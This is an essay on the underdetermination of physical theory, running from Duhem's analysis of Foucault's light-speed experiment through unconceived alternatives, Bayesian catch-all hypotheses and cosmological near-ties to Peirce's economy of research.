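# Underdetermination of physical theory, and how interest and neglect decide which hypotheses get tested

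## What does it mean to say that evidence underdetermines a physical theory?

Evidence underdetermines a physical theory when it does not settle which of several theories, or which revision of a theory, to accept. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, illustrates this with a grocery bill in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Someone spent $10 on apples and oranges, and apples cost $1 while oranges cost $2. If they bought *a* apples and *o* oranges, then *a* + 2*o* = 10. They can't have bought six oranges, which would cost $12, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. The bill is good evidence because it excludes almost every other combination, but it does not determine which of these four they bought.

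This problem is less tidy in physics, where nobody can list all the possible theories of light the way a shopper can list all the possible baskets. The puzzle also states the prices, but their counterparts in physics are further beliefs that may themselves be wrong. The French physicist and historian of science Pierre Duhem (1954) gave the classic account of both difficulties in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, an early twentieth-century chapter translated into English that year. He used a single experiment on light to show both.

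### Foucault's experiment, and where to put the blame

Physicists in the early nineteenth century had two theories of light. Newton, and after him Laplace and Biot, took it to be a stream of tiny projectiles (the emission theory). Huygens, Young and Fresnel took it to be waves in the ether, a medium they supposed filled space. Both theories explained why a ray bends when it enters water, but the emission theory required light to travel faster in water than in air, while the wave theory required it to travel slower.

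On the emission theory, water pulls each particle of light inward as it crosses the surface. The pull acts at right angles to the surface, so it doesn't change the particle's speed along the surface. Therefore *v*(air) sin *i* = *v*(water) sin *r*, where *i* and *r* are the angles between the ray and the perpendicular in air and in water. The refractive index, sin *i* / sin *r*, then equals *v*(water) / *v*(air). For water the index is about 4/3, so light should travel a third faster in water than in air. The wave theory gives the inverse ratio, which makes light a quarter slower in water.

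François Arago worked out how to compare the speeds of light in air and water with a spinning mirror, but his eyesight was too poor to do it himself. The mirror had to turn more than 1,000 times a second to separate light that had crossed air from light that had crossed an equal length of water, according to Whewell's addition to a later edition of his history of science. Hippolyte Fizeau and Léon Foucault each made the comparison in 1850. Foucault saw a greenish spot in the eyepiece, to the right of a colourless one. The greenish light had come through the water, and its position showed that it had arrived late. According to the Académie des sciences, Foucault ended his thesis by declaring the "system of emission" incompatible with the facts.

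The word "system" is the right one, and Duhem insisted on it. The prediction that failed does not follow from the idea that light is made of particles. It follows from that idea together with a good deal else:

1. Luminous bodies throw out light as tiny projectiles, at great speed.
2. The matter of a transparent body attracts and repels these projectiles.
3. The forces are very strong at minute distances and vanish at appreciable ones, so that they change a projectile's speed only near the surface.
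4. The projectiles obey the ordinary laws of mechanics.
5. The apparatus turns a late arrival into a shift of the spot in a known direction.

Duhem states items 1 to 3 and mentions that several more lie behind them; items 4 and 5 are two that the argument needs. To test item 1, one must use the others as auxiliary assumptions, which are further beliefs, for example about instruments or conditions, needed to derive a prediction from a hypothesis. If all five are true, light travels faster in water than in air. It does not, so at least one of the five is false, but logic alone does not determine which. Even interpreting the spots depends on item 5. Kyle Stanford remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* that a greenish spot beside a whitish one shows nothing about the speed of light without background information.

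Holist underdetermination means that a failed prediction does not show which of the assumptions behind it is false. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect a patient the way a watchmaker takes apart a stopped watch to inspect each wheel, and so has to guess where the illness is from symptoms of the whole body.

Physicists sometimes keep a hypothesis that an experiment seems to refute by changing another assumption. Franz Neumann had assumed that in polarized light the vibration runs parallel to what opticians call the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener deduced from this that two beams crossing in a particular arrangement should produce light and dark bands. He found no such bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. Henri Poincaré then showed that Neumann's assumption could be kept. Wiener had taken the brightness of light to measure the average kinetic energy of the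 vibration, but if it measures the average potential energy instead, the missing bands don't contradict Neumann.

Nobody did as much for the emission theory. Duhem wrote that if physicists had "attached some value to this task", they would undoubtedly have built a system of optics on the particle hypothesis that agreed with Foucault's result. On his account, physicists abandoned the theory partly because they weren't interested in repairing it.

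It is harder to say how large a part this played. Duhem was confident that the emission theory could be repaired, but he produced no repaired version, and one would have had to do much more than agree with Foucault's result. Biot had already spent years adding corrections and extra hypotheses to the theory while Fresnel kept producing new experiments in favour of waves. By 1850 the Newtonian explanation of refraction was, in Whewell's phrase, "the last remnant of the Emission Theory". The physicists who declined to repair the theory had reasons drawn from evidence, and Duhem thought so too. Biot gave it up after Foucault's result, although pure logic did not compel him to. Duhem thought that holding out longer would have shown a lack of "good sense", his name for the judgement scientists use when logic alone cannot decide. He warned that passions and interests cloud this judgement, whereas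 some later sociologists of science would make the stronger claim that interests settle the matter.

In 1905 Albert Einstein brought particles back, proposing that light of frequency ν carries its energy in separate quanta of size *h*ν, where *h* is Planck's constant. Unlike Newton's projectiles, these quanta do not speed up on entering water, and Einstein expected wave optics to go on accounting for reflection, refraction and diffraction. His proposal therefore does not vindicate Biot, but it does bear out Duhem's narrower point that Foucault had not permanently ruled out the idea that light comes in particles.

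### Rivals that nobody has listed

Duhem had a second argument, which works even if one sets aside the problem of blame. Suppose that everything else in both systems of optics is certain, so that Foucault's result refutes only the particle hypothesis. The result still does not prove that light is a wave in the ether. Arago thought it did, because he took light to be either a body or a wave. His reasoning would be sound in geometry, where one of two contradictory theorems must be true, but two hypotheses in physics seldom contradict each other in this way, since both may be false. James Clerk Maxwell had meanwhile shown that light might just as well be a periodic electrical disturbance, which was neither of Arago's two options.

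Maxwell's disturbance is still a wave, so a considerable part of Arago's view survived. The mechanical picture of a vibrating ether, which the defenders of waves had believed in, did not survive, and Foucault's experiment could not have shown that it was wrong. The general lesson is that eliminative inference (accepting a hypothesis because evidence has ruled out the other candidates) gives certainty only to someone who has all the candidates. The physicist, in Duhem's words, is "never sure he has exhausted all the imaginable assumptions".

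This is contrastive underdetermination, in which the same evidence supports two or more rival theories equally well, or nearly so. John Stuart Mill had noticed the problem decades earlier, also while thinking about the ether. In a passage of *A System of Logic* reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes account tolerably well for all the known phenomena, and that there are probably a thousand more, equally possible, which "our minds are unfitted to conceive". Such hypotheses are now called unconceived alternatives, meaning serious rival theories that fit the present evidence but that nobody has thought of yet.

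Defenders of the idea often illustrate it with curves. Suppose three measurements, at *x* = 0, 1 and 2, lie on the line *y* = *x*. The curve *y* = *x* + *c* · *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) also fits them for any number *c*, because the added term is zero at all three points. A fourth measurement on the line, at *x* = 3, rules out every value of *c* except zero, but if the added term is multiplied by (*x* − 3), infinitely many curves fit again. The mathematics is correct, but its relevance to physics is less certain. Physicists rarely choose fundamental theories by fitting curves to data points, as Kyle Stanford cautions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a rival that anyone can write down in a line of algebra is not yet a serious theory.

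### Ties that later evidence can break

Underdetermination is transient when rivals are tied on the evidence in hand but later evidence could separate them. The grocery puzzle is an example, because the four baskets hold nine, eight, seven and six pieces of fruit, so counting them would settle it. The emission and wave theories were tied in this way over the bending of light until somebody could spin a mirror fast enough.

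Underdetermination is permanent when no possible evidence could decide between two theories. This requires the theories to be empirically equivalent, meaning that they make the same predictions about everything that can be observed. In the standard example, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen drew from Newton, one version of Newton's physics has the universe as a whole at rest, and another has it moving at a constant velocity. Newton's laws connect forces with changes of velocity, so this motion makes no difference that anyone inside the universe could measure.

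Philosophers disagree about how serious such cases are. Kyle Stanford notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a Newtonian can decline to say anything about the drift and lose nothing worth keeping. John Earman offers a more serious example, in which one theory treats Newtonian gravity as a field of force and the other treats it as a curvature of spacetime. John Norton replies that these are one theory in two notations. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue more generally that a tie between theories that looks permanent today may turn out to be transient. What people can observe depends on their instruments, and what a theory predicts depends on its auxiliary assumptions, both of which change. Convincing examples of permanent ties remain few, and all of them come from highly mathematical physics. Transient ties are much more common, but someone has to gather the evidence to break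 them.

### Quine's web, and two planets

Duhem had confined his claim to physics. He thought a physiologist could set the theory aside while cutting a nerve root to see whether the animal loses movement, whereas a physicist needs theory to read any instrument. The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended the claim to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. He pictured a person's beliefs as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges and faces it "only as a corporate body". When experience conflicts with these beliefs, something has to change, but there is wide latitude in choosing what. "Any statement can be held true come what may", provided one makes drastic enough adjustments elsewhere, if need be by pleading hallucination. This does not make it reasonable to keep any belief whatever. In practice, a person who finds no brick houses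 on Elm Street gives up the belief that there are some. Quine attributed this to conservatism, a preference for disturbing as few beliefs as possible, and to the wish for simplicity. He later weakened his claim somewhat, holding that tests bear on a "critical semantic mass" of claims, not on the whole of science. Critics think even this goes too far. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, argues that the general thesis rests on an impoverished account of induction.

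Still, a reasonable repair that works in one case can fail in another. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted. Astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the auxiliary assumption that the solar system has only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, also advances slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but it does not exist. Explaining Mercury's orbit instead required replacing Newton's mechanics with Einstein's general theory of relativity.

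Before astronomers searched for either planet, there was little logical difference between the cases for Neptune and Vulcan, and the success with Neptune was a reasonable ground for expecting Vulcan. Kyle Stanford concludes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Duhem's "good sense" promises very little relief from the problem of underdetermination. That seems fair for judgements made before a search. But astronomers knew where to look for both planets, and because they looked, they found out that the Vulcan hypothesis was wrong.

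### Acceptance, pursuit and four ways to lose

To accept a theory is to believe it or rely on it, while to pursue it is to work on developing and testing it. People often do one without the other. An astronomer could search for Vulcan while doubting that it was there, and an engineer relies on Newton's mechanics every day without testing it. Acceptance should rest on evidence, but a decision to pursue a theory may also depend on the resources required, how promising the idea looks, or what colleagues would think. Pursuit still affects acceptance, because a test that nobody runs yields no evidence. After 1850 physicists had good grounds for not accepting the emission theory, but they also stopped pursuing it, so Duhem's opinion that it could have been saved has never been tested.

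A theory that has lost may therefore be in any of four conditions.

| Condition | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The theory contradicts the evidence, given auxiliary assumptions that nobody has good reason to doubt | Newton's system of emission, taken as a whole, after 1850 |
| Outcompeted on the evidence | Its defenders can still square it with the observations, but the evidence supports a rival better | The particle hypothesis as Biot patched it, against Fresnel's waves |
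| Formulated but neglected | Someone has stated the theory and no evidence has refuted it, but nobody has developed or tested it | The bare particle hypothesis after Biot gave up, if Duhem was right that a repair was possible |
| Never conceived | The theory would fit the evidence, but nobody has thought of it | General relativity, while astronomers were hunting for Vulcan |

The emission theory appears three times because its classification depends on the date and on whether one means Newton's whole system or only the idea that light consists of particles. Other cases are no easier to classify, because outcompeted and neglected theories look similar, with few supporters and no recent experiments. To tell them apart, one has to find out what evidence stood against the theory when people stopped working on it, and whether anyone has since derived a new prediction from it and tested that prediction.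 A theory that nobody has conceived has no such record, and historians can identify it as unconceived only after someone has thought of it.

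## What must be true for evidence to leave only one theory standing?

An eliminative inference has this form:

1. H1 or H2 or H3 is true.
2. H2 is false.
3. H3 is false.
4. Therefore H1 is true.

The first three lines entail the fourth, but they are hard to establish. Establishing line 1 requires a complete list of candidates. Establishing lines 2 and 3 requires someone to run tests whose results depend on which candidate is true. Duhem's problem of blame also affects lines 2 and 3, but even a physicist who was certain of every auxiliary assumption would still need the complete list and the results of suitable tests.

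### A list with a gap in it

Evidence seldom refutes a physical hypothesis outright. More often it makes the hypothesis less probable, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for working out by how much. To apply the theorem to an incomplete list, one adds a catch-all hypothesis, C, which states that none of the hypotheses so far formulated is true. If H1 and H2 are the only hypotheses anyone has formulated, and they can't both be true, then exactly one of H1, H2 and C is true. For a piece of evidence E:

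P(H1 | E) = P(E | H1) · P(H1) / [P(E | H1) · P(H1) + P(E | H2) · P(H2) + P(E | C) · P(C)]

Here P(H1) is the prior probability of H1, before the evidence comes in. P(E | H1) is the likelihood, the probability of getting this evidence if H1 is true. P(H1 | E) is the posterior probability of H1, after the evidence comes in.

Suppose the priors are 0.5 for H1, 0.3 for H2 and 0.2 for C. An experiment then gives a result that had a probability of 0.8 if H1 is true, 0.05 if H2 is true, and some unknown *x* if C is true. The posterior of H1 is 0.4 / (0.415 + 0.2*x*), which falls as *x* rises.

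| Value of *x* | Posterior of H1 | Posterior of H2 | Posterior of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

The odds of H1 against H2 are 0.4 to 0.015, or about 27 to 1, whatever *x* is. The probability that H1 is true is much less certain because it depends on *x*, which nobody can calculate. That value is an average over all the theories that C covers, weighted by how probable each one is, and nobody can derive a prediction from an unstated theory.

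Further experiments do not necessarily help. If a second experiment has the same likelihoods, the odds of H1 against H2 rise to about 427 to 1. But if C predicts every result exactly as well as H1 does, the odds of H1 against C stay at 0.5 to 0.2, and the probability of H1 cannot rise above 0.71, however many experiments it passes. Someone who began with less confidence in the list would end up with a lower probability for H1. With priors of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.6, and *x* at 0.5, the first experiment leaves H1 at 0.39, so it is probably false even though it is favoured over H2 by 27 to 1.

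Tests therefore compare named hypotheses well, but they reveal less about whether the best of them is true. *Thou shalt not take sides* (2015) argues that scientists can compare two ideas without considering any others, but would ideally need to consider every possible explanation to give either idea a real probability. It concludes that they should keep producing new explanations, including disreputable ones.

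Physicists can at least estimate how likely it is that the right explanation is one nobody has thought of. Low-energy supersymmetry is the proposal that every known kind of particle has a partner light enough for accelerators to produce. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) considers several facts that supporters count in its favour, and assigns a probability that something else explains each one. For one of these facts, nobody has proposed any explanation except a grand unified theory, which would merge three of the forces of nature. The model still assigns a modest probability to an explanation nobody has conceived, based on past experience in similar cases. Its pessimist gives such explanations a higher probability than its optimist does, so two physicists who agree about every known theory can still disagree about supersymmetry.

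The gap matters more when one of the candidates can explain almost anything. Some searches for alien technology attribute to aliens whatever known natural processes can't explain. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) compares this approach to Sherlock Holmes's. A large survey will always contain some very unusual natural signals. If one star in a thousand produces a certain signal by chance, a survey of 10,000 stars will find about ten. Even a signal that no known natural process could produce only supports the conclusion that the known natural explanations are wrong. The right explanation may be a natural process that astronomers haven't discovered.

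### Ruling out theories that nobody has stated

A physicist who has good reason to think *x* is small can manage without a complete list. Norton describes a family of accounts of evidence that use this idea, on which a result supports a hypothesis only if the result would very probably not have occurred had the hypothesis been false. In a randomised medical trial, for example, researchers randomly choose who gets the treatment, so the treatment is the only systematic difference between the two groups. If the treated patients do better, this is evidence that the treatment works, and nobody has to list everything else that might have cured them. However, the trial doesn't show why the treatment works, and physicists usually want that kind of explanation.

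Physicists can test many theories of gravity at once by describing each theory in a broad class with ten numbers, which determine its predictions for the solar system. In general relativity, two of these numbers equal one and the other eight equal zero. Astronomers measure the numbers, and each measurement rules out every theory in the class with a different value. Koberinski, Falck and Smeenk (2023) point out in *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* that the theories ruled out include ones nobody has formulated yet.

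Evidence has even refuted a theory before physicists paid it any attention. In the 1910s Gunnar Nordström proposed a theory of gravity that fitted within special relativity and described gravity by a single number at each point in space. According to Pitts's *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory* (2011), physicists neglected an obvious variant of this theory, in which the particles that carry gravity would have mass, until at least 1968. Neither version can account for the bending of light by gravity, which astronomers observed in 1919, so physicists did not miss a correct theory. But the neglect led many to believe, mistakenly, that special relativity could not have accommodated gravity even if light did not bend.

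Sometimes physicists can deduce a hypothesis from the evidence instead of eliminating its rivals one by one. In the 1910s they used measurements of heat radiation to argue that energy must change in jumps, which few were then inclined to accept. Norton notes that such deductions need strong auxiliary assumptions, which can have independent evidence of their own. The ten numbers also depend on assumptions, because they cover only theories that share certain basic features. These methods can make *x* small only for someone who has good grounds for the assumptions.

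### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen objected to inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting whichever available hypothesis explains the evidence best. Scientists can choose only from the explanations they have thought of, so their choice may be "the best of a bad lot". Dellsén adapts one of van Fraassen's examples in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and their cheese disappears. They think of three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but it is still very improbable, and they have missed the obvious explanation that there is a mouse.

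In *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997), Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen himself, state the premise that the inference leaves out, which is that no explanation people have failed to think of is as good as the best one they have. They ask for a reason to think the truth is among the explanations considered, but do not claim that it is probably missing. Van Fraassen had earlier argued that the best available theory is a random member of a large, probably infinite, class of equally good ones, which would make it very improbable. The 1997 paper concedes that he seems to have overstated his case, but maintains that the mere possibility of equally good rivals makes it unwarranted to infer the theory from the evidence. This still seems too strong, because in the worked example H1 has a probability of 0.78 when *x* is 0.5, even though C remains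 possible.

Stathis Psillos replied that scientists already know a great deal when they invent hypotheses, and that this knowledge narrows the range in which the truth could lie. Ladyman and colleagues objected that the usual arguments for believing this background knowledge are themselves inferences to the best explanation. Psillos countered that van Fraassen needs background knowledge too, since even someone who only wants a theory that is right about everything observable must hope that scientists have thought of one. But van Fraassen would have to assume much less, because many theories could be right about everything observable and only one can be true.

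Peter Lipton, a leading defender of inference to the best explanation, suggested comparing a hypothesis with its own negation, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén objects that a negation usually explains nothing, so any explanation, however poor, would come out ahead. If someone comes home to a broken lock and missing valuables, "there was a break-in" explains what they see, but its negation doesn't. The worked example has the same difficulty, because the negation of H1 is "H2 or C", and nobody can calculate how well that predicts the evidence without knowing *x*.

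Lipton also argued that the objection undermines itself. Anyone who makes it grants that scientists can rank the available theories reliably. But scientists need roughly true background theories to do this, and they found those by the same process of inventing and ranking, so they must be good at inventing true theories. Dellsén replies that "reliably" has two meanings. Scientists may be good at ranking theories by how well the evidence supports them, but they can do this with false background theories. Nobody can directly rank theories by how close they are to the truth. In the early twentieth century, geologists ranked the theory that continents are fixed above Alfred Wegener's theory that they drift. Continents do move, but the evidence geologists had at the time arguably favoured this ranking.

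Jonah Schupbach's defence is that any form of inference gives bad results when its inputs are bad. Nobody blames deductive logic when a false premise leads to a false conclusion. But Dellsén points out that in the case of the missing cheese, every premise is true. The noises are real and a prank is the best of the three explanations considered, yet the conclusion is still improbable.

The more promising replies change the rule. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations of Inference*, allows people to infer the best explanation only once they have justified beliefs about all the easily available ones, which happens fairly late in an inquiry. This deals with the mouse example, since anyone who searched properly would have thought of the mouse. It seems less helpful with general relativity, which was not easily available to the astronomers hunting for Vulcan. Davey's rule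 also makes acceptance depend on how hard people have looked for rivals, so a community that neglects them loses some of its right to infer that its favourite is true.

A long search that finds no rivals to a theory may itself be evidence for that theory. The philosopher Richard Dawid defends a "no alternatives argument" of this kind. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) considers how the argument applies to inflation, the theory that the early universe briefly expanded extremely fast. The paper acknowledges that people may have overlooked a better theory.

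### Rivals that no test could separate

Even a complete list of candidate theories would not be enough if two of them made the same predictions. Van Fraassen gives the example of Newtonian universes that drift at different speeds. If a whole universe is given an extra constant velocity **v**, a body's position **r** becomes **r** + **v***t* at time *t*. Every body's velocity changes by **v**, but its acceleration stays the same because **v** is constant, and the distances between bodies stay the same because they all shift together. Newton's gravitational forces depend only on masses and distances, so force still equals mass times acceleration for every body, whatever **v** is.

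Earman's example of Newtonian gravity as curved spacetime relies on a different coincidence, that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. In the usual version, gravity pulls a falling apple away from a straight path. In the version that Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs worked out in the 1920s, there is no gravitational force, and the apple follows the straightest path in a curved spacetime. The two can agree because the apple's mass appears both in the force on it and in its resistance to that force. The mass therefore cancels, and the path can be treated as a feature of spacetime rather than of the apple.

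Earman's other case comes from general relativity, which allows universes with different overall shapes. Space might go on forever, or it might wrap around, so that a traveller who kept going in one direction could return to the starting point. If space expands so fast that light can never travel all the way around, even an observer who lived forever could not tell which was true. Norton regards such examples as contrived. He adds that the combined observations of observers in different places could settle the matter, although the observers could never bring them all together.

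Earman thinks a few concrete examples of underdetermination are enough to raise the worry that "only a lack of imagination" keeps us from seeing many more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of science disagree and want to see a serious rival before they give up a theory. André Kukla tried to supply rivals for every theory. One rival to any theory T is the claim that T is false but everything it implies about observations is true. Another is the claim that the world obeys T whenever anyone is looking and some other theory when nobody is.

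Kyle Stanford concludes that such recipes produce two kinds of rivals, neither of which raises a special problem for science. Kukla's recipe works on any belief, so it merely repeats Descartes's worry that a demon might be deceiving him about everything. Van Fraassen's recipe adds a claim to a particular theory without changing its predictions, and a Newtonian who is wrong about the drift is still right about almost everything else.

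Laudan and Leplin point out that an apparent tie between theories may not last. A standard reply is that a theory might always have some equivalent rival, even if the rival changes. But Laudan and Leplin also deny that theories with the same observable consequences must have the same support. If one follows from a more general theory and the other doesn't, evidence for the general theory favours the first. Norton's example is a geology in which God created the world in 4004 BC, complete with fossils. It predicts the same fossils as ordinary geology, but nothing about the fossils supports 4004 BC over 8004 BC or last Tuesday.

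Norton also doubts that proven ties can show that ties are common. A short proof that two theories make the same predictions normally has to translate the structure of one into that of the other. If the translation works, they may well be one theory in two forms. Anything left over is probably superfluous, since the other theory makes the same predictions without it. Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity but adds that the ether is at rest in one particular frame of reference. No observation could identify that frame, and most physicists dropped the idea.

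Norton's argument is a good reason not to generalise from the textbook examples, but it does not show that ties are rare. Two theories with very different structures could make the same predictions even if no one could prove it. The argument is also less decisive where physicists disagree about which structure is superfluous, as they do about pilot-wave theory, a version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions.

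### Near-ties in working physics

Pitts describes a kind of underdetermination that nobody can dismiss as one theory in two forms, because the rival theories make different predictions. In James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, photons have no mass, and the electric potential around a charge falls off with distance *r* as 1/*r*. In Alexandru Proca's version, photons have a small mass *m*, and the potential falls off as e^(−*r*/λ)/*r*. The length λ equals ħ/(*mc*), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *c* is the constant usually called the speed of light. The smaller the mass, the longer λ is, and the harder it is to tell the two theories apart.

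An experiment might one day detect a photon mass if there is one, but no experiment of finite precision can show that the mass is exactly zero. According to one estimate that Pitts cites, the age of the universe alone makes a mass below roughly 10⁻⁶⁶ grams impossible to measure. For that mass, λ would be about 37 billion light years.

The evidence can still make one theory much more probable than its rivals. Suppose someone gives massless photons a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over masses between zero and some maximum. An experiment that rules out all but the lowest tenth of this range raises the probability of massless photons to 0.91, and one that rules out all but the lowest hundredth raises it to 0.99. The probability rises less for someone who started out thinking a very tiny mass was likely, and Pitts doubts that experiments will ever remove the disagreement completely.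 He also warns against assuming that every theory has such close rivals. When physicists add mass in the same simple way to the kind of theory that describes the nuclear forces, and take quantum mechanics into account, some predictions differ from those of the massless version by a fixed amount, however small the mass is.

Cosmologists face this problem with dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. They describe it by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, *w*, and usually assume that *w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*), where *a* is the size of the universe relative to today. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, meaning a fixed energy density of empty space, then *w*₀ is −1 and *w*ₐ is 0. *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology* (Wolf and Read, 2025) reports that recent results from DESI, a large survey of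 galaxies, favour a changing dark energy at a significance of four standard deviations. If these results hold up, they will rule out the cosmological constant but leave a great many theories of how dark energy changes.

Many of these theories attribute dark energy to a field, φ, whose energy depends on its value. In one of them the energy is *A*(1 + cos(φ/*f*)), where *A* and *f* are constants. For small φ this is approximately 2*A* − *A*φ²/(2*f*²), which is the energy in another theory, the simplest "hilltop" model. When φ is a tenth of *f*, the next term in the cosine is less than a thousandth of the φ² term. Because *w* has stayed close to −1, the field can't have moved much, so observations to date cover only the region where the two theories agree. In the cosine model the energy never falls below zero and the acceleration ends without a collapse, whereas in the hilltop model the energy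 eventually becomes negative and the universe collapses.

Inflation has a similar problem. Theories of inflation differ mainly in two measurable numbers. One describes how the strength of the early universe's density fluctuations varies with their size. The other, *r*, is the strength of the gravitational waves from inflation relative to that of the density fluctuations. Cosmologists have measured the first number but have not detected the waves. They once expected *r* to be large enough to observe, but in several simple kinds of model it can be many orders of magnitude too small for the next generation of experiments to detect.

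Wolf and Read think these ties are very likely permanent, barring a revolution in what people can observe. They consider several ways to break them on other grounds. If future measurements found *r* to be about 0.01, there would be a strong case for a theory in which the Higgs field drove inflation, because physicists already know the Higgs field exists. For dark energy, they suggest accepting only what the rival theories share, the constant and the φ² term. That is reasonable, but it gives up on predicting how the universe will end, on which the theories differ.

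Koberinski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about attempts to extend the method of ten numbers to the whole universe. Several theories can share the same values, so the method might rule out every other theory and still leave those tied. Cosmology therefore does have ties, but only among theories that observations have not ruled out. Observations have already ruled out a universe that contains only matter and radiation and obeys general relativity in the usual way, and they may yet rule out the cosmological constant.

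### Tests that nobody has made

A test can rule out a theory only once someone has run it. Arago's plan for a spinning mirror did not count against the emission theory until Fizeau and Foucault carried it out. In the worked example, the probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if nobody runs the experiment.

Somebody also has to work out what each theory predicts. The example assumed that H2 gave the result a probability of 0.05, but physicists would know this only if someone had developed H2 far enough to calculate it. If nobody has, the likelihoods of both H2 and C are unknown, and the posterior of H1 could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1, even though H1 predicts the result well. Physicists can no more compare a neglected alternative with the evidence than they can one that nobody has conceived.

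This work can be slow and expensive. The Dark Energy Survey used a sample of 100 million galaxies to study how dark energy affects the universe, and the Euclid space telescope is designed to make more precise measurements. Koberinski and colleagues complain that philosophers who ask only whether a theory fits the available data overlook how much effort goes into designing experiments and working out what the theory implies. Scientists can use Bayes' theorem to update their beliefs once they have a result, but someone must first decide that a theory is worth the effort of testing.

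## How do scientists decide which hypotheses are worth testing?

Every test takes time, money and skill that could have gone into another, so scientists have to leave most hypotheses untested. In 1879 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who measured gravity with pendulums for the US Coast Survey, published a theory of how they should choose, which he called the economy of research.

### Peirce's rule

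Peirce began with measurements. He let *r* stand for the probable error of a result, which is the size of error that the result has an even chance of exceeding, and *s* for its precision, 1/*r*. A small reduction d*r* in the error has a utility of *U* d*r*, and the matching gain d*s* in precision has a cost of *V* d*s*. The "economic urgency" of a study is the ratio of the two:

urgency = (*U* d*r*) / (*V* d*s*) = *r*² · *U* / *V*

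The *r*² appears because *s* = 1/*r*, so reducing the error by d*r* raises the precision by d*r*/*r*².

Peirce then estimated *U* and *V*. Halving the error of an average takes four times as many observations, so the total cost grows as *s*². The cost of each further gain is therefore *V* = *ks*, where *k* is larger for more expensive studies. Uncertainty is costly because people do more than they need to in order to be safe. From this Peirce derived *U* = *hr*/√(*a* + *r*²), where *h* reflects the cost of the wasted effort and *a* is a constant. Together these give:

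urgency = (*h*/*k*) · *r*⁴ / √(*a* + *r*²)

Urgency grows as *r*³ when *a* is very small and as *r*⁴ when *a* is very large, so doubling the uncertainty makes a study 8 to 16 times as urgent. Doubling the value of the answer or halving the cost only makes it twice as urgent.

In *Economy of Research*, Peirce argued that scientists should start with the study that gives the best return on its cost, continue until another would give an equal return, and then pursue both. He added that on some subjects, any information may cost more than it is worth. He thought most new money should go to new fields, because the first discoveries in a field are often cheap. William Wollaston, for example, did important chemistry with a few test tubes on a tea tray.

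The exact powers of *r* depend on Peirce's assumptions about measurement, and a hypothesis has no probable error. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he gave simpler advice for hypotheses. If one takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, scientists should test the quicker one first, even if it seems a good deal less likely.

Suppose hypothesis A has a probability of 0.5 and takes 30 days to test, while its rival B has a probability of 0.2 and takes three days. Each test is conclusive, and A and B can't both be true, so a researcher who confirms one can stop. Testing A first takes 30 days, plus three more in the half of cases where A is false, for an average of 31.5 days. Testing B first takes three days, plus 30 more in the 80% of cases where B is false, for an average of 27. The researcher should therefore start with the hypothesis that has the higher ratio of probability to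 testing time.

Peirce thought scientists should usually give little weight to how likely a hypothesis seems, because such judgements are mostly subjective. He made an exception for extreme cases. If a man claimed to be able to turn lead into gold, Peirce would tell him, "I haven't time to make gold." Peirce may have discounted likelihood too much, since A should be tested first if B's probability is below 0.05. But B can be almost ten times less probable than A and still deserve to be tested first.

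### Pursuing a theory without believing it

Peirce's rule is for choosing which hypotheses to pursue, not which to accept. In a 1902 plan for a series of memoirs on logic, including *On the Justification of Abduction*, he wrote that any hypothesis that explains the facts is legitimate, but that scientists still have to choose one suitable for testing. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* he compared this choice to putting a case on a court's docket, which commits nobody to a verdict.

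Larry Laudan proposed in 1977 that scientists should use different standards for accepting a theory and for pursuing it. They should accept the theory with the best overall record of solving problems, after allowing for the problems it has left unsolved or created. But they can reasonably pursue a theory that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if its overall record is much weaker. Suppose an old theory has solved 60 problems, only one of them in the past five years, and a new theory has solved six, all in the past five years. A physicist could rely on the old theory while working on the new one. Laudan's standard for pursuit explains how a new theory can attract researchers before it catches up with its rivals, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to pursue a neglected alternative, which has solved nothing lately because nobody is working on it.

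The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, doubts that two standards are enough. Someone who believes the better-supported theory because they want true beliefs should apparently pursue it too, since working on a theory that is probably false is likely to produce more falsehoods. Kitcher thinks pursuing the weaker theory starts to look rational only when the researcher belongs to a community and cares about what it learns. This seems too strict, because even someone working alone would save 4.5 days on average by testing B before A. But Kitcher is right that a community has additional reasons to pursue theories its members think are false.

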